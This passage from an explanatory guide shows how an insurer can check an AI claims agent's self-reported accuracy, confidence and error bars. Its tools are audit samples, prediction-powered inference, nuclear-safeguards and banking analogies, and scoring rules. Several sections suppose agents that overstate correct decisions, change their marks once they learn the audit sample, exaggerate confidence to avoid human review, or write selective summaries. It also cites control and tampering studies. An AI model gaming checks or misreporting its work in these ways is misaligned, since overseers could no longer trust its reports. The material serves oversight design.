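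| Total | 176 | 24 | 200 |

The agent counted 188 correct decisions and the auditor 176. All 12 disagreements are decisions that the agent wrongly marked as correct, so it overstated the share of correct decisions in the sample by 12/200, or 6.0 percentage points. The corrected estimate for all the claims is 94.2 − 6.0 = 88.2%.

In symbols, let aᵢ be 1 if the agent marked claim i as correct and 0 if not, and let yᵢ be the auditor's verdict on the same scale. If Ā is the agent's average over all the claims and n is the number of audited files, then

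estimate = Ā + (1/n) × Σ(yᵢ − aᵢ),

where the sum covers only the audited files. If the auditor read all 2,000 files, the formula would give the true rate exactly. The insurer knows Ā, so it only has to estimate the average difference between the verdicts and the marks. In a random sample, that average is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but it is right on average.

The standard error depends on how much these differences vary from file to file. The average of n values has a standard error of √(σ²/n), where σ² is the variance of single values (the square of their standard deviation). The difference is −1 for 6% of the files and 0 for the rest, so the variance is 0.06 − 0.06² = 0.0564 and the standard error is √(0.0564/200), or 1.7 percentage points. If the insurer used only the auditor's verdicts, the estimate would be 88.0%, the variance 0.88 × 0.12 = 0.1056, and the standard error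 2.3 points.

The corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.7 points and a 95% confidence interval from 84.9% to 91.5%, which excludes the required 93%. The interval from the sample alone also excludes 93%, but it reaches 92.5%. To get the same standard error without the agent's marks, the auditor would have to read about 375 files instead of 200, which would take another 44 hours.

The insurer's decision is about future claims, and a different 2,000 claims would have given a slightly different rate. Allowing for that raises the standard error from 1.7 to about 1.8 points, which doesn't change the conclusion.

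### What false marks do to the estimate

If the agent gives more false marks, the correction grows to match. Suppose the true rate is 88% and the auditor reads 200 files:

| How the agent marks its decisions | Rate it reports | Average correction | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurately | 88% | 0 | 0 |
| As in the example | 94% | −6 points | 1.7 points |
| Every decision correct | 100% | −12 points | 2.3 points |
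| By tossing a coin | 50% | +38 points | 4.2 points |

The corrected estimate averages 88% in all four cases, so false marks don't bias it, but they make the differences more variable, which widens the interval. An agent that marks every decision as correct gives the insurer no information, so the result is the same as from the sample alone. Random marks add noise, which makes the estimate less precise than one from the sample alone.

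The formula breaks down when there are very few disagreements. If the auditor agreed with all 200 marks, the formula would give a standard error of zero, as though the insurer had read every file. But by the 3/n rule from the discussion of recomputation, up to about 1.5% of the marks could still be false, and the true rate could be as low as 92.7%. Even if an audit of 200 files found no disagreements, that wouldn't be enough to let this agent work unattended.

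Clearing a good agent can take a much larger audit than ruling out a bad one. Suppose the true rate is 94.2%, and the agent made ten mistakes in each direction among its 2,000 marks. To have an 80% chance that the whole interval for these claims will be above 93%, the insurer needs to audit roughly 430 files, compared with about 1,200 without the agent's marks. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with software for planning audits that combine predictions with a checked sample.

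### What can still go wrong

The correction works only if the agent can't adapt its marks to the audit. Suppose it learns which 200 files the insurer has chosen and corrects its 12 false marks there. Its reported rate falls to 1,872 out of 2,000, or 93.6%, but it now agrees with the auditor on every audited file, so the correction is zero. The insurer would estimate a rate of 93.6% when the true rate is about 88%. Storing a hash of the marks before the draw prevents this, provided the agent couldn't predict the draw.

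The insurer also has to draw the files at random from its own complete list of claims. If it audits only claims that took less than a day to settle, it may find two false marks in 200 and estimate 93.2%. Auditors can introduce the same bias if they swap files that lack documents for ones that are easier to judge. It is safer to keep the difficult files in the sample and count any that nobody can judge as wrong.

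Claims needn't all have the same probability of being audited, as long as the insurer knows the probabilities. It could audit large claims at twice the rate of small ones, then give each audited large claim half the weight of a small one in the calculation.

The auditor's verdicts must also be correct. If the auditor overlooks three of the 12 false marks, the correction shrinks to 4.5 points and the estimate rises to 89.7%. A larger sample won't reduce this error if the auditor keeps overlooking the same share. The insurer should hide the agent's marks from the auditor, who might otherwise defer to them, and have a second person judge some of the files separately. If the two often disagree, the rules may be too unclear to support a precise success rate.

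### Prediction-powered inference

Machine learning researchers know this method as part of prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) combined a small set of reliable measurements with a model's predictions for a much larger set. It notes that its formula for an average is the difference estimator from survey statistics. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) cites 1976 work on a generalised version.

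Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the correction to other statistics, such as medians and regression coefficients (which measure how one quantity changes with another). Suppose the insurer wants to know the median amount that it should have paid per claim, and the agent has estimated the right amount for all 2,000. The insurer can test whether the median might be €1,200:

1. By the agent's figures, 50% of all claims are at or below €1,200.
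2. In the 200 audited files, the agent's figures put 51% at or below €1,200, but the auditor's put only 46% there.
3. The correction is −5 points, so the corrected share is 45%.

If the ten disagreements are all in the same direction, the margin of error is about 3 points. The corrected share is then clearly below 50%, so the median must be higher than €1,200. The insurer repeats the test for other amounts, and the amounts it does not rule out form the confidence interval.

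The original method can do worse than the sample alone when the predictions are poor, as the coin-tossing agent shows. *PPI++* (2023) solves this with a weight, λ, that controls how much the predictions count:

estimate = λĀ + (1/n) × Σ(yᵢ − λaᵢ).

A weight of 0 gives the sample estimate alone, and a weight of 1 gives the difference estimator. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed weight, even if the predictions are biased. In a small audit, the best weight is approximately Cov(y, a)/Var(a). The covariance is the average of y × a minus the product of the two averages, and it measures how closely the marks follow the verdicts. In the insurer's sample, the covariance is 0.88 − 0.88 × 0.94 = 0.0528 and the variance of the marks is 0.0564, so the best weight is 0.94, which hardly improves on a weight of 1. For the coin-tossing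 agent, the best weight is close to 0, which brings the standard error back down from 4.2 to 2.3 points.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions of the method on house prices that a model had predicted from satellite images. These gave narrower confidence intervals than the known prices alone. But when the researchers used the same houses to train the model and to correct it, the intervals became too narrow and missed the true value too often. When the chance of a price being available depended on the price itself, every method gave biased results, including the one that ignored the predictions.

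The insurer could make the training mistake by accident, by showing the agent the auditor's 200 verdicts to help it improve its marks. The new marks would probably fit those files unusually well, so the insurer would need a fresh sample to correct them. For someone training a new model, Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, offer a method that makes better use of the checked data. It trains the model on part of the data and measures its errors on the rest, then rotates the parts. They found this consistently more powerful than setting aside one fixed part for training.

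### How nuclear inspectors use the difference

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has a similar problem. Plant operators supply all the data for a plant's material balance, and inspectors verify them with independent measurements, as *Nuclear material accountancy and data verification (the muf-d-problem)* describes. The balance gives the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

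MUF = beginning inventory + receipts − shipments − ending inventory.

An IAEA technical manual (1982) defines a second quantity, D, which estimates how much errors or falsifications in the operator's data have distorted the MUF. Inspectors remeasure a sample from each group of items, subtract their values from the operator's, and multiply the average difference by the number of items in the group. They then add the results for the beginning inventory and receipts and subtract those for shipments and the ending inventory. MUF − D is the inspectors' estimate of how much material is missing. Like the insurer's 94.2 − 6.0, it is a reported figure minus its estimated error.

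The manual gives an example of a plant that starts with 1,000 units, receives 500 and ships 800, so it should have 700 left. Somebody removes 100. With perfect measurements of every item, the result doesn't depend on how the operator tries to hide the loss:

| What the operator records | MUF | D | MUF − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true ending inventory of 600 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A false ending inventory of 700 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
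| Shipments overstated by 20 and the ending inventory by 30 | 50 | −50 | 100 |

Inspectors could instead first test whether D differs significantly from zero and, if it doesn't, rely on the operator's MUF. According to the manual, using MUF − D is more likely to detect a loss. For example, if the insurer's auditor finds only three false marks in 200, all too favourable, the correction is 1.5 points with a standard error of about 0.9. That isn't significant at the usual 5% level, so an insurer that tested first would accept the 94.2%, even though the corrected estimate of 92.7% is below the threshold.

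A difference needn't mean that anyone cheated. In another of the manual's examples, a shipper and a receiver both measured 22 cylinders of uranium. Their totals differed by 3.48 pounds of uranium-235, which is less than the standard deviation of 3.82 pounds expected from measurement errors alone.

A few large falsifications are harder to find by sampling. Suppose the agent hides overpayments of €250,000 on each of two claims. A random audit of 200 files would miss both 81% of the time, and the insurer would have no sign that its estimate of total payments was off by €500,000. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic* describes the same danger for inspectors. Falsification makes D vary more, because the result depends on whether the sample includes the falsified items. Inspectors who plan for ordinary measurement errors and assume a normal distribution can therefore greatly overestimate their chance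 of detecting it.

Nuclear inspectors deal with this by combining two kinds of check, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). They measure many containers quickly and roughly to find large losses from a few, and measure a random sample more sensitively to find small losses from many. The insurer could likewise compare every payment above €50,000 with the repair bill and have the auditor read a random sample of all the files.

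The IAEA does something similar to storing the agent's marks before the draw. According to its glossary, operators at some plants send their data to a "mailbox" in nearly real time, and inspectors arrive at random with little notice. An operator who has already declared a container's contents can't adjust the declaration after the inspectors choose that container.

### Figures that somebody else reports

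An overseer sometimes doesn't need to remeasure a quantity because another party has already reported it. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, in which the authorities thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half. Tax evasion was close to zero on income that third parties such as employers and banks had also reported, but substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported.

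The next year, the authorities sent some taxpayers letters threatening an audit. These letters and the earlier audits led people to declare more self-reported income, but had no effect on how much they declared of the income that third parties also reported. The audits probably missed some undeclared cash, so the real difference in underreporting between the two kinds of income may be larger. For an overseer, a separate report is useful even if it deters nobody, because it also reveals honest mistakes.

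For the insurer, garages, banks and customers can supply such reports. The agent says it handled 116 claims incorrectly. If customers win appeals on 150 of the 2,000 claims, and the agent already had all the evidence it needed to decide those 150 correctly, the true rate of correct handling can't be higher than 1,850 out of 2,000, or 92.5%. The insurer then doesn't need to read any more files before refusing to let the agent work unattended. Few appeals would be much weaker evidence in the agent's favour, because many customers don't appeal and those who were overpaid have no reason to.

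### When a second estimate shares the first one's errors

Comparing two measurements can't reveal an error that both contain. If a shared sampling procedure makes uranium look 1% more concentrated than it is, the operator's and inspector's measurements will both be 1% too high, and the difference between them will be zero. In the IAEA manual's example of a factory making plutonium fuel, such shared errors account for about a fifth of the variance in the plant's MUF. They have a standard deviation of about 1.5 kilograms of plutonium, and remeasuring more items the same way wouldn't reduce it.

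An insurance auditor can make the same errors as the agent. If the agent assembled the files and left out a letter from the customer, both will judge the claim without it. If both rely on the same app to estimate repair costs from photographs, both will repeat the app's mistakes. The auditor should therefore get documents directly from the insurer's systems and have a mechanic inspect some of the cars.

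Using a second AI model instead of a human auditor creates a similar risk. Suppose the agent marks 1,884 of its 2,000 decisions as correct, but 120 of those are wrong, so the true count is 1,764, or 88.2%. A second model that overlooked 20% of these mistakes would find 96 of them and lower the count to 1,788, or 89.4%. But if the second model misread the same policy clause as the agent did and overlooked 80% of the mistakes, it would find only 24. The count would then fall to 1,860, or exactly 93%, and the agent would pass.

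Adding more models may not help much if their errors are correlated. When the errors of k models have equal variance and each pair has a correlation of ρ, the average of their estimates is only as accurate as the average from k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten models is less accurate than the average of two independent ones.

Correlated errors are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random wrong answers to questions with four options would match a third of the time. Models with the same developer or architecture had more errors in common, but so did larger and more accurate models from different developers. The study's models are now old, so its figures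 may not apply to current ones. Still, it gives the insurer a reason not to assume that a second model from a different developer will make independent errors.

*When does a second model help?* (2026), cited by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, found that a reviewer running on a different model from the agent can catch errors that a reviewer running on the same model misses. The reviewer's ability mattered as much as its independence, so a weak model from another company may be a poor choice.

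In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' study, the results depended heavily on which of two judges graded the papers. The first judge passed six of 30 papers. The second passed 12, including seven that the first had failed, and failed one that the first had passed. Each judge gave almost the same answers when it graded a paper again, so repeating the grading with one judge would have revealed little of this disagreement. The two judges agreed on 81% of the individual integrity verdicts, but they would have agreed on roughly 70% by chance because both marked most conditions as met.

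The second judge, a Claude model, was particularly lenient towards Anthropic's agents. Their failure rate on individual conditions was 8.6 points lower than under the first judge, compared with 2.2 points for OpenAI's agents and 3.8 for the open-weight ones. With only 30 papers, these differences could be due to chance, and the judges also ran in different software. Nobody has settled the 438 verdicts on which the judges disagreed, so it isn't clear whether six or 12 is closer to the truth. To find out, the researchers would need people to judge a random sample of the papers, and could then use those verdicts to correct either judge's figures.

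The insurer can do the same with its second model. It has the model mark all 2,000 claims, without showing it the auditor's verdicts, and compares the results with the 200 audited files. If the model also accepted ten of the agent's 12 false marks, its agreement with the agent is weak evidence that the agent's marks are correct. The insurer can still use the second model's marks in the difference estimator instead of the agent's. The two models don't need to be independent, because the auditor's verdicts correct for any errors they share.

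### When nobody can audit the difficult cases

All these corrections require someone who can judge every case in a random sample, even the hardest. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) studied what to do when nobody can. They built four data sets with several measurements meant to show whether an AI system achieved a result, but sometimes all the measurements are wrong.

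In one data set, short programs try to protect or steal a diamond from a simulated vault. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and a text description of its contents. In one example, a rock of the same hardness has replaced the diamond, and altered code reports the right shine and description. All three measurements agree, but they are no better than one because the programs could tamper with all of them.

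A detection method receives a group of simple cases, in which the measurements are always right, and a larger group that includes tampering, without being told which measurements in the larger group are false. Roger and colleagues scored each method by how often it rated a real success above a faked one. Their methods did better than simple alternatives on most of the data sets, but were still imperfect. The researchers had written the tampering into the data themselves, so the tests did not cover tampering that a model had learnt by itself.

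An insurer would face this problem if its auditors could judge ordinary car claims but not complicated commercial ones. It couldn't reliably draw conclusions about the commercial claims from an audit of the car claims. A tampering detector might identify suspicious commercial claims, but without correct verdicts on some of them, the insurer couldn't measure how many false marks the detector missed.

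Some of the same researchers later studied how to use an AI system safely even if it may be trying to cause harm. In *AI Control* (2023), Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues had a powerful but untrusted model write programs, while a weaker trusted model looked for hidden flaws and people checked a few of the programs. Sending the most suspicious work to people is a good way to catch sabotage, but those cases aren't a random sample. If the insurer's auditor reads the 100 most suspicious claims and finds 40 false marks, that doesn't mean 40% of all the marks are false. The insurer can correct those 40 marks, but it still needs a random sample of the remaining 1,900 claims to estimate the overall rate.

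## Confidence levels and error bars supplied by the agent

The insurer's agent states how confident it is in each decision, and the insurer could use those statements to choose which claims its staff read. If every claim below 90% goes to a person, the agent in effect decides what gets reviewed. An agent can supply three kinds of estimate about its own reliability:

| Estimate | Example | What the insurer might use it for |
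|---|---|---|
| Confidence in one case | 90% sure that refusing claim 0001 was right | Sending doubtful claims to a person |
| Error bar on a statistic | 94.2%, plus or minus 1.0 points | Deciding whether the agent has passed the 93% threshold |
| Estimate that a whole task succeeded | 80% sure that a repaired scoring program works | Accepting the work or having the agent try again |

Suppose the agent is at least 90% confident about 1,800 of its 2,000 decisions, and staff read the other 200 files and find 60 wrong decisions. If the true rate of correct decisions is 88%, as in the audit example, 240 decisions are wrong, and 180 of them are in files that nobody read. The system would still seem to work, because it sent staff a group of files with many errors. Reading more of the low-confidence files wouldn't reveal the other 180 errors.

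### Comparing stated confidence with outcomes

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defines confidence as calibrated if a share p of all predictions made with confidence p are correct. To test this, the insurer groups the agent's claims by stated confidence and has the auditor judge a random sample from each group. The agent's own judgments of whether its claims are correct can't be used in this test.

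Suppose the auditor reads 100 claims on which the agent was 90% confident and finds that the agent was right on 72. If that confidence were accurate, the number right would average 90, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1), or 3. A result of 72 is six standard deviations below that average, so chance can't reasonably explain it. A result of 86 would be only 1.3 standard deviations below and wouldn't justify any conclusion.

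Researchers often summarise calibration with the expected calibration error. They group claims by stated confidence, then average the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each group by its number of claims. If an agent states 90% confidence in half its claims, of which 72% are correct, and 99% confidence in the other half, of which 95% are correct, the error is (18 + 4)/2, or 11 percentage points.

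An agent can have zero calibration error without being useful. If it is right 88% of the time and states 88% for every claim, its confidence levels don't help the insurer choose which files to read. AUROC, a second measure, shows how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The insurer needs a high AUROC to pick the files most worth reading, but it also needs to know how often the agent is wrong when confident before leaving the rest unread.

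### How well agents predict their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench Pro. One copy of a model wrote the repair. Another copy then examined it, without access to the test results, and estimated the probability that it worked:

| Model | Repairs that worked | Average estimate | AUROC |
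|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

Across the three models, 72% of the confidence estimates for failed repairs were 70% or higher. An overseer who sent only repairs with estimates below 70% to a person would have missed most of the failures. When the researchers told the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate, the 72% fell to 45%.

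For GPT-5.2 Codex, the bug hunt lowered estimates for good and bad repairs almost equally. A simple statistical correction of the original estimates worked better, with a calibration error of 0.01 compared with 0.30. But the correction only rescales the estimates and can't improve their AUROC of 0.58, so they are still little help in deciding which repairs need a person's attention.

Models may also be overconfident about the same tasks. Before any work began, all three models predicted success or failure on each task. They agreed on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

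Seeing more of the work doesn't reliably make an agent's confidence estimates more accurate either. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every step of 499 software tasks. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. In another experiment, models could accept or decline coding contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Their choices were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high, so many models accepted contracts they should have declined.

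Agents seem to judge their answers better when they search the web for facts than when they repair software. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) found an average AUROC of 0.85 for the confidence that five open-weight models stated at the end of research tasks. Halfway through, it was no higher than 0.60. One explanation is that early confidence often concerns a lead that the agent later drops. On one benchmark, agents dropped at least one lead in 87% of runs. Li and colleagues recommend using the final confidence to decide whether to start again, which worked better in their experiments than intervening midway. The difference from software may arise because an agent can often see whether it has found a page that confirms its answer, while a faulty repair can look correct.

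A much more capable model was still badly overconfident in August 2026. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved problems in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving. They excluded 13, mostly because someone had already solved them or the wording was faulty. The model solved nine of the other 87:

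| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (4.8%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5.3%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (17.6%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (37.5%) |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The calibration error was 51 percentage points, but the AUROC was 0.71. The model solved 24% of the problems it gave itself at least a 75% chance of solving, and 7% of the rest. Its estimates were therefore a reasonable guide to which problems to try first, though not to how many it would solve. The way the problems were selected probably makes the model look more overconfident than it is, because problems whose difficulty it underestimated were more likely to be included.

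A correction to an agent's stated confidence that works for one type of claim may fail for another. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 11 models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones.

Agents also express unfounded confidence in words. Garikaparthi and colleagues describe a research agent that called its system's state "strong" when the system's average score was about 17 and the score to beat was 3,395.

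### Why a correctly calculated error bar can be too narrow

The agent's margin of 1.0 points follows correctly from 1,884 marks out of 2,000, but it can be too small even if every mark is right.

The usual formula assumes the claims are independent. If one hailstorm damages 20 cars and the agent misunderstands the hail clause, it may get all 20 claims wrong. For groups of m claims in which each pair of results has correlation ρ, the standard error is multiplied by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With groups of 20 and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.7. The margin becomes 1.7 points and the interval runs from 92.5% to 95.9%, so the insurer can no longer rule out a rate below 93%. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found a factor of about three on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

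A margin from a single run also leaves out variation between runs. The agent might apply one reading of an ambiguous clause to every claim in one run and a different reading in another. If the true rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the margin would be about 1.9 points instead of 1.0. The insurer can't measure that variation without several runs.

Repeated runs can lead an agent to report a margin of error that is too small. Five runs on the same 2,000 claims produce 10,000 decisions, and an agent that treated them as 10,000 separate claims would report a margin of less than half a percentage point. Miller recommends averaging the repeated results for each question, then calculating the standard error from those averages.

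Reporting only the best of ten batches, as in the earlier example, also makes the error bar unreliable. A 95% interval around one batch's rate lies entirely above the true rate about 2.5% of the time. The best batch's interval contains the true rate only if none of the ten intervals lies above it, which has a probability of about 0.975¹⁰, or 78%. For the best of 100 batches, the probability is about 8%.

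### Testing whether intervals contain the true value

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. To measure it, the insurer could have the agent give a 95% range for the final repair bill on each of 200 claims, then compare the ranges with the actual bills. If the ranges are accurate, about ten bills should fall outside them, with a standard deviation of 3.1. If 30 do, the ranges are too narrow.

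An error bar on a success rate is harder to test because the insurer rarely knows the true rate. The insurer could test it on an archive of, say, 100,000 old decisions that people have checked. It would repeatedly draw about 2,000 of them, have the agent calculate an interval from each sample, and count how many intervals contain the archive's overall rate. It should draw all the claims from a storm together, because drawing claims individually would break up the groups that make the error bar too narrow.

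In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models to give a range for the order of magnitude of quantities such as the number of pennies that would cover Pennsylvania. The models' 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time on average. Asking for greater certainty made almost no difference with GPT-4o mini, whose coverage was 63% for 90% intervals and 64% for 99% intervals. These were small models, and the researchers didn't test whether larger ones do better.

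They corrected the intervals with a method called conformal prediction. Suppose the insurer has 199 repair bills and the agent's 95% range for each:

1. For each bill, it calculates how far the true amount fell outside the range. The value is negative if the amount was inside.
2. It sorts these values from lowest to highest and takes number 190, which is 95% of 199 + 1, rounded up if necessary.
3. If that value is €300, it extends both ends of every future range by €300.

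The new ranges will contain at least 95% of future bills on average, however bad the agent's original ranges were. This guarantee holds only if future claims come from the same process as the 199. It also applies to all claims together, so the ranges could still contain far fewer of the bills for a rare type of vehicle.

### How supervisors test banks' own risk figures

Bank supervisors have relied for decades on risk figures that banks compute with their own models. One such figure is the one-day value-at-risk at 99%, which is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only 1% of days. A lower figure can reduce the capital a bank must hold, so banks have a reason to understate it. The standard test dates from *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), published by the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision. Supervisors count the exceptions,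 which are the days when the loss exceeded the bank's figure.

Over 250 trading days, an accurate model should have 2.5 exceptions on average. A result of 0 to 4 is in the green zone, 5 to 9 in the yellow or amber zone, and 10 or more in the red zone. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the error rates of this test, which lead to these probabilities:

| Share of days the figure really covers | Green | Amber | Red |
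|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, as claimed | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

An accurate bank has an 11% chance of missing the green zone, while a bank whose losses exceed its figure twice as often as it claims still has a 44% chance of landing in it. No single threshold keeps both kinds of error low, so the committee chose three zones, with an amber zone in which a supervisor can ask for more information. These percentages assume that days are independent, but bad days tend to cluster in a crisis.

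The current rules, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, raise a bank's capital requirement when its model has too many exceptions. The multiplier used to set capital is 1.50 in the green zone, 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone and 2.00 in the red zone, where the supervisor may also ban the model. A day with a missing figure counts as an exception, so a bank can't improve its result by leaving out a bad day. The supervisor counts exceptions once with actual losses and once with the losses the bank would have made if it hadn't traded that day, and uses the higher count.

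The rules now test individual trading desks too. A desk loses the right to use its model after more than 12 exceptions at 99% or 30 at 97.5% in a year. It must also show that the profits and losses its risk model produces are close to those from the bank's main pricing systems.

Value-at-risk is the same whether losses on the worst days are slightly above the figure or ten times as large. The Basel rules therefore now base capital requirements on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days, though they still use value-at-risk to count exceptions. The Federal Reserve's *Fact Sheet on Proposals* (2026) sets out a plan to make the same change in the United States.

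Banks can avoid these tests by using a standard formula instead of their own models, and many seem to prefer that. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that temporary relief from the rules has done little to encourage banks in Europe to use their own models. Risk managers expect a further reform to increase that use only slightly, according to *FRTB revamp won't restore models to past glory, risk managers say* (Wilkes, 2026).

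The insurer could apply the same zones to 250 randomly chosen claims on which its agent was 99% confident, and count a missing confidence level as an error. The main difficulty is cost, because the insurer has to pay an auditor to check whether each decision was right, whereas a bank's losses appear in its accounts the next day.

### Scores that reward honest confidence

A developer can also reward an agent for accurate confidence by using a scoring rule, which calculates a score from the stated confidence and the outcome. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best score on average by reporting what they believe.

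The best-known example is the Brier score, (q − y)², where q is the stated confidence and y is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. If the true probability of being right is p, the average score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term doesn't depend on q, so the average score is lowest when q equals p. An agent with an 80% chance of being right averages 0.16 if it states 80% and 0.17 if it states 90%. The similar score |q − y| isn't proper, because the same agent would average 0.32 for stating 80% and 0.20 for stating 100%, and so could improve its score by exaggerating.

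*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) combines the Brier score with a reward for correct answers. The model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score in both cases. If an answer has probability p of being correct and the model states p as its confidence, the average reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². An answer that is more likely to be correct therefore always earns more on average, so the model gains nothing by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence to avoid the penalty.

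Other proper scoring rules can fail here. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, less than the 0 earned by an answer that is certain to be wrong and is given 0% confidence.

### When stated confidence decides what gets reviewed

These results assume that the forecaster cares only about the score. Suppose the insurer's agent earns 1 minus the Brier score on each claim but loses 0.05 whenever a claim goes to a person, because its training rewarded finishing work without help. Claims below 90% go to a person. On a claim where the agent has an 80% chance of being right, its choices are:

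| Stated confidence | Average reward from the score | Cost of review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| 90% (exaggerated) | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 |

The agent does better by exaggerating whenever (0.9 − p)² is less than 0.05, where p is the claim's true probability. This covers every claim with a true probability between about 68% and 90%, and these are among the claims that most need review.

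The problem is worse if the insurer learns the outcome only for claims that a person reviews, because the agent could then state 90% or more for everything and never receive a bad score. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) describes a general version of this problem, from earlier work by Chen and Kash. When a forecast determines which action the decision maker takes, only that action's outcome becomes known, and ordinary proper scoring rules no longer ensure honesty.

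The insurer can correct for the missing outcomes by auditing some high-confidence claims at random. If it audits 5% of them and multiplies their Brier scores by 20, the penalty is on average the same as if it had audited them all.

Random audits don't remove the agent's 0.05 incentive to avoid review. The insurer could cancel it by adding 0.05 to the reward for every claim that goes to a person, if it knew the size of the incentive. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules that compensate experts for their interest in a decision. Otherwise, the insurer could give the Brier score more weight. If the weight were ten times as large, the agent would gain from exaggerating only when its actual confidence was between about 83% and 90%.

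The penalties from rare audits also vary a lot, which matters if the agent is risk-averse. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) shows that quadratic scoring rules, which include the Brier score, aren't proper for risk-averse forecasters. Several models in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment behaved as if they were risk-averse.

The audits are worth doing even if scores have no effect on the agent. In the example at the start of this section, the insurer could audit 150 of the 1,800 high-confidence claims. With 180 errors among the 1,800, it should find about 15. If the agent's average confidence in those decisions was 97%, the insurer would expect only four or five errors, and 15 is about five standard errors above that. The insurer can then use the audit-sample method to estimate how many wrong decisions the low-confidence review missed.

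### What training has improved

Post-training, the stage that turns a language model into a useful assistant or agent, may cause some of the overconfidence. According to *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026), models are often well calibrated before this stage and can lose that calibration during it. Rewarding models only for correct answers encourages guessing, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer.

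Damani and colleagues compared the ordinary reward with their combined one on a model with 7 billion parameters. On questions like those used in training, the calibration error was 0.37 with the ordinary reward and 0.03 with the combined one, and accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.40 before either kind of training. It rose to 0.46 with the ordinary reward and fell to 0.21 with the combined one, which is still large. Avoiding damage from post-training wouldn't have been enough to make the model's stated confidence reliable, because its error on the first set was already 0.53 before either kind of training.

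An agent may state its confidence many steps before the outcome is known. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, therefore scored the confidence at each step against whether the whole task succeeded. In simulated household tasks, this cut another small model's calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing its success rate.

The trained agent got better at predicting from the first step which tasks it would fail. It had more trouble telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Such an agent could help the insurer identify difficult types of claim, but it might miss its own mistake on a particular claim.

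## Written summaries supplied by the agent

The insurer's agent supplies a written summary along with its figures and confidence levels, and a busy manager may read only the summary. Unlike a figure, a summary has no definition that fixes its contents, so the agent chooses which facts to include and how precisely to state them. Those choices can mislead a reader even if every sentence is true.

Suppose the agent's marks are all accurate this time, so it really handled 1,884 claims correctly and 116 incorrectly. It could write:

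> I decided all 2,000 November claims. I got 1,884 right and 116 wrong: 60 motor claims, 39 home claims and 17 travel claims. In 70 of the 116, I refused a customer the company should have paid. I haven't corrected any of these decisions.

Or it could write:

> I decided all 2,000 November claims and checked every decision against the company's rules. On motor claims, the largest group, I was right 95% of the time. The log contains the result of each check, and no customer is still waiting for a decision.

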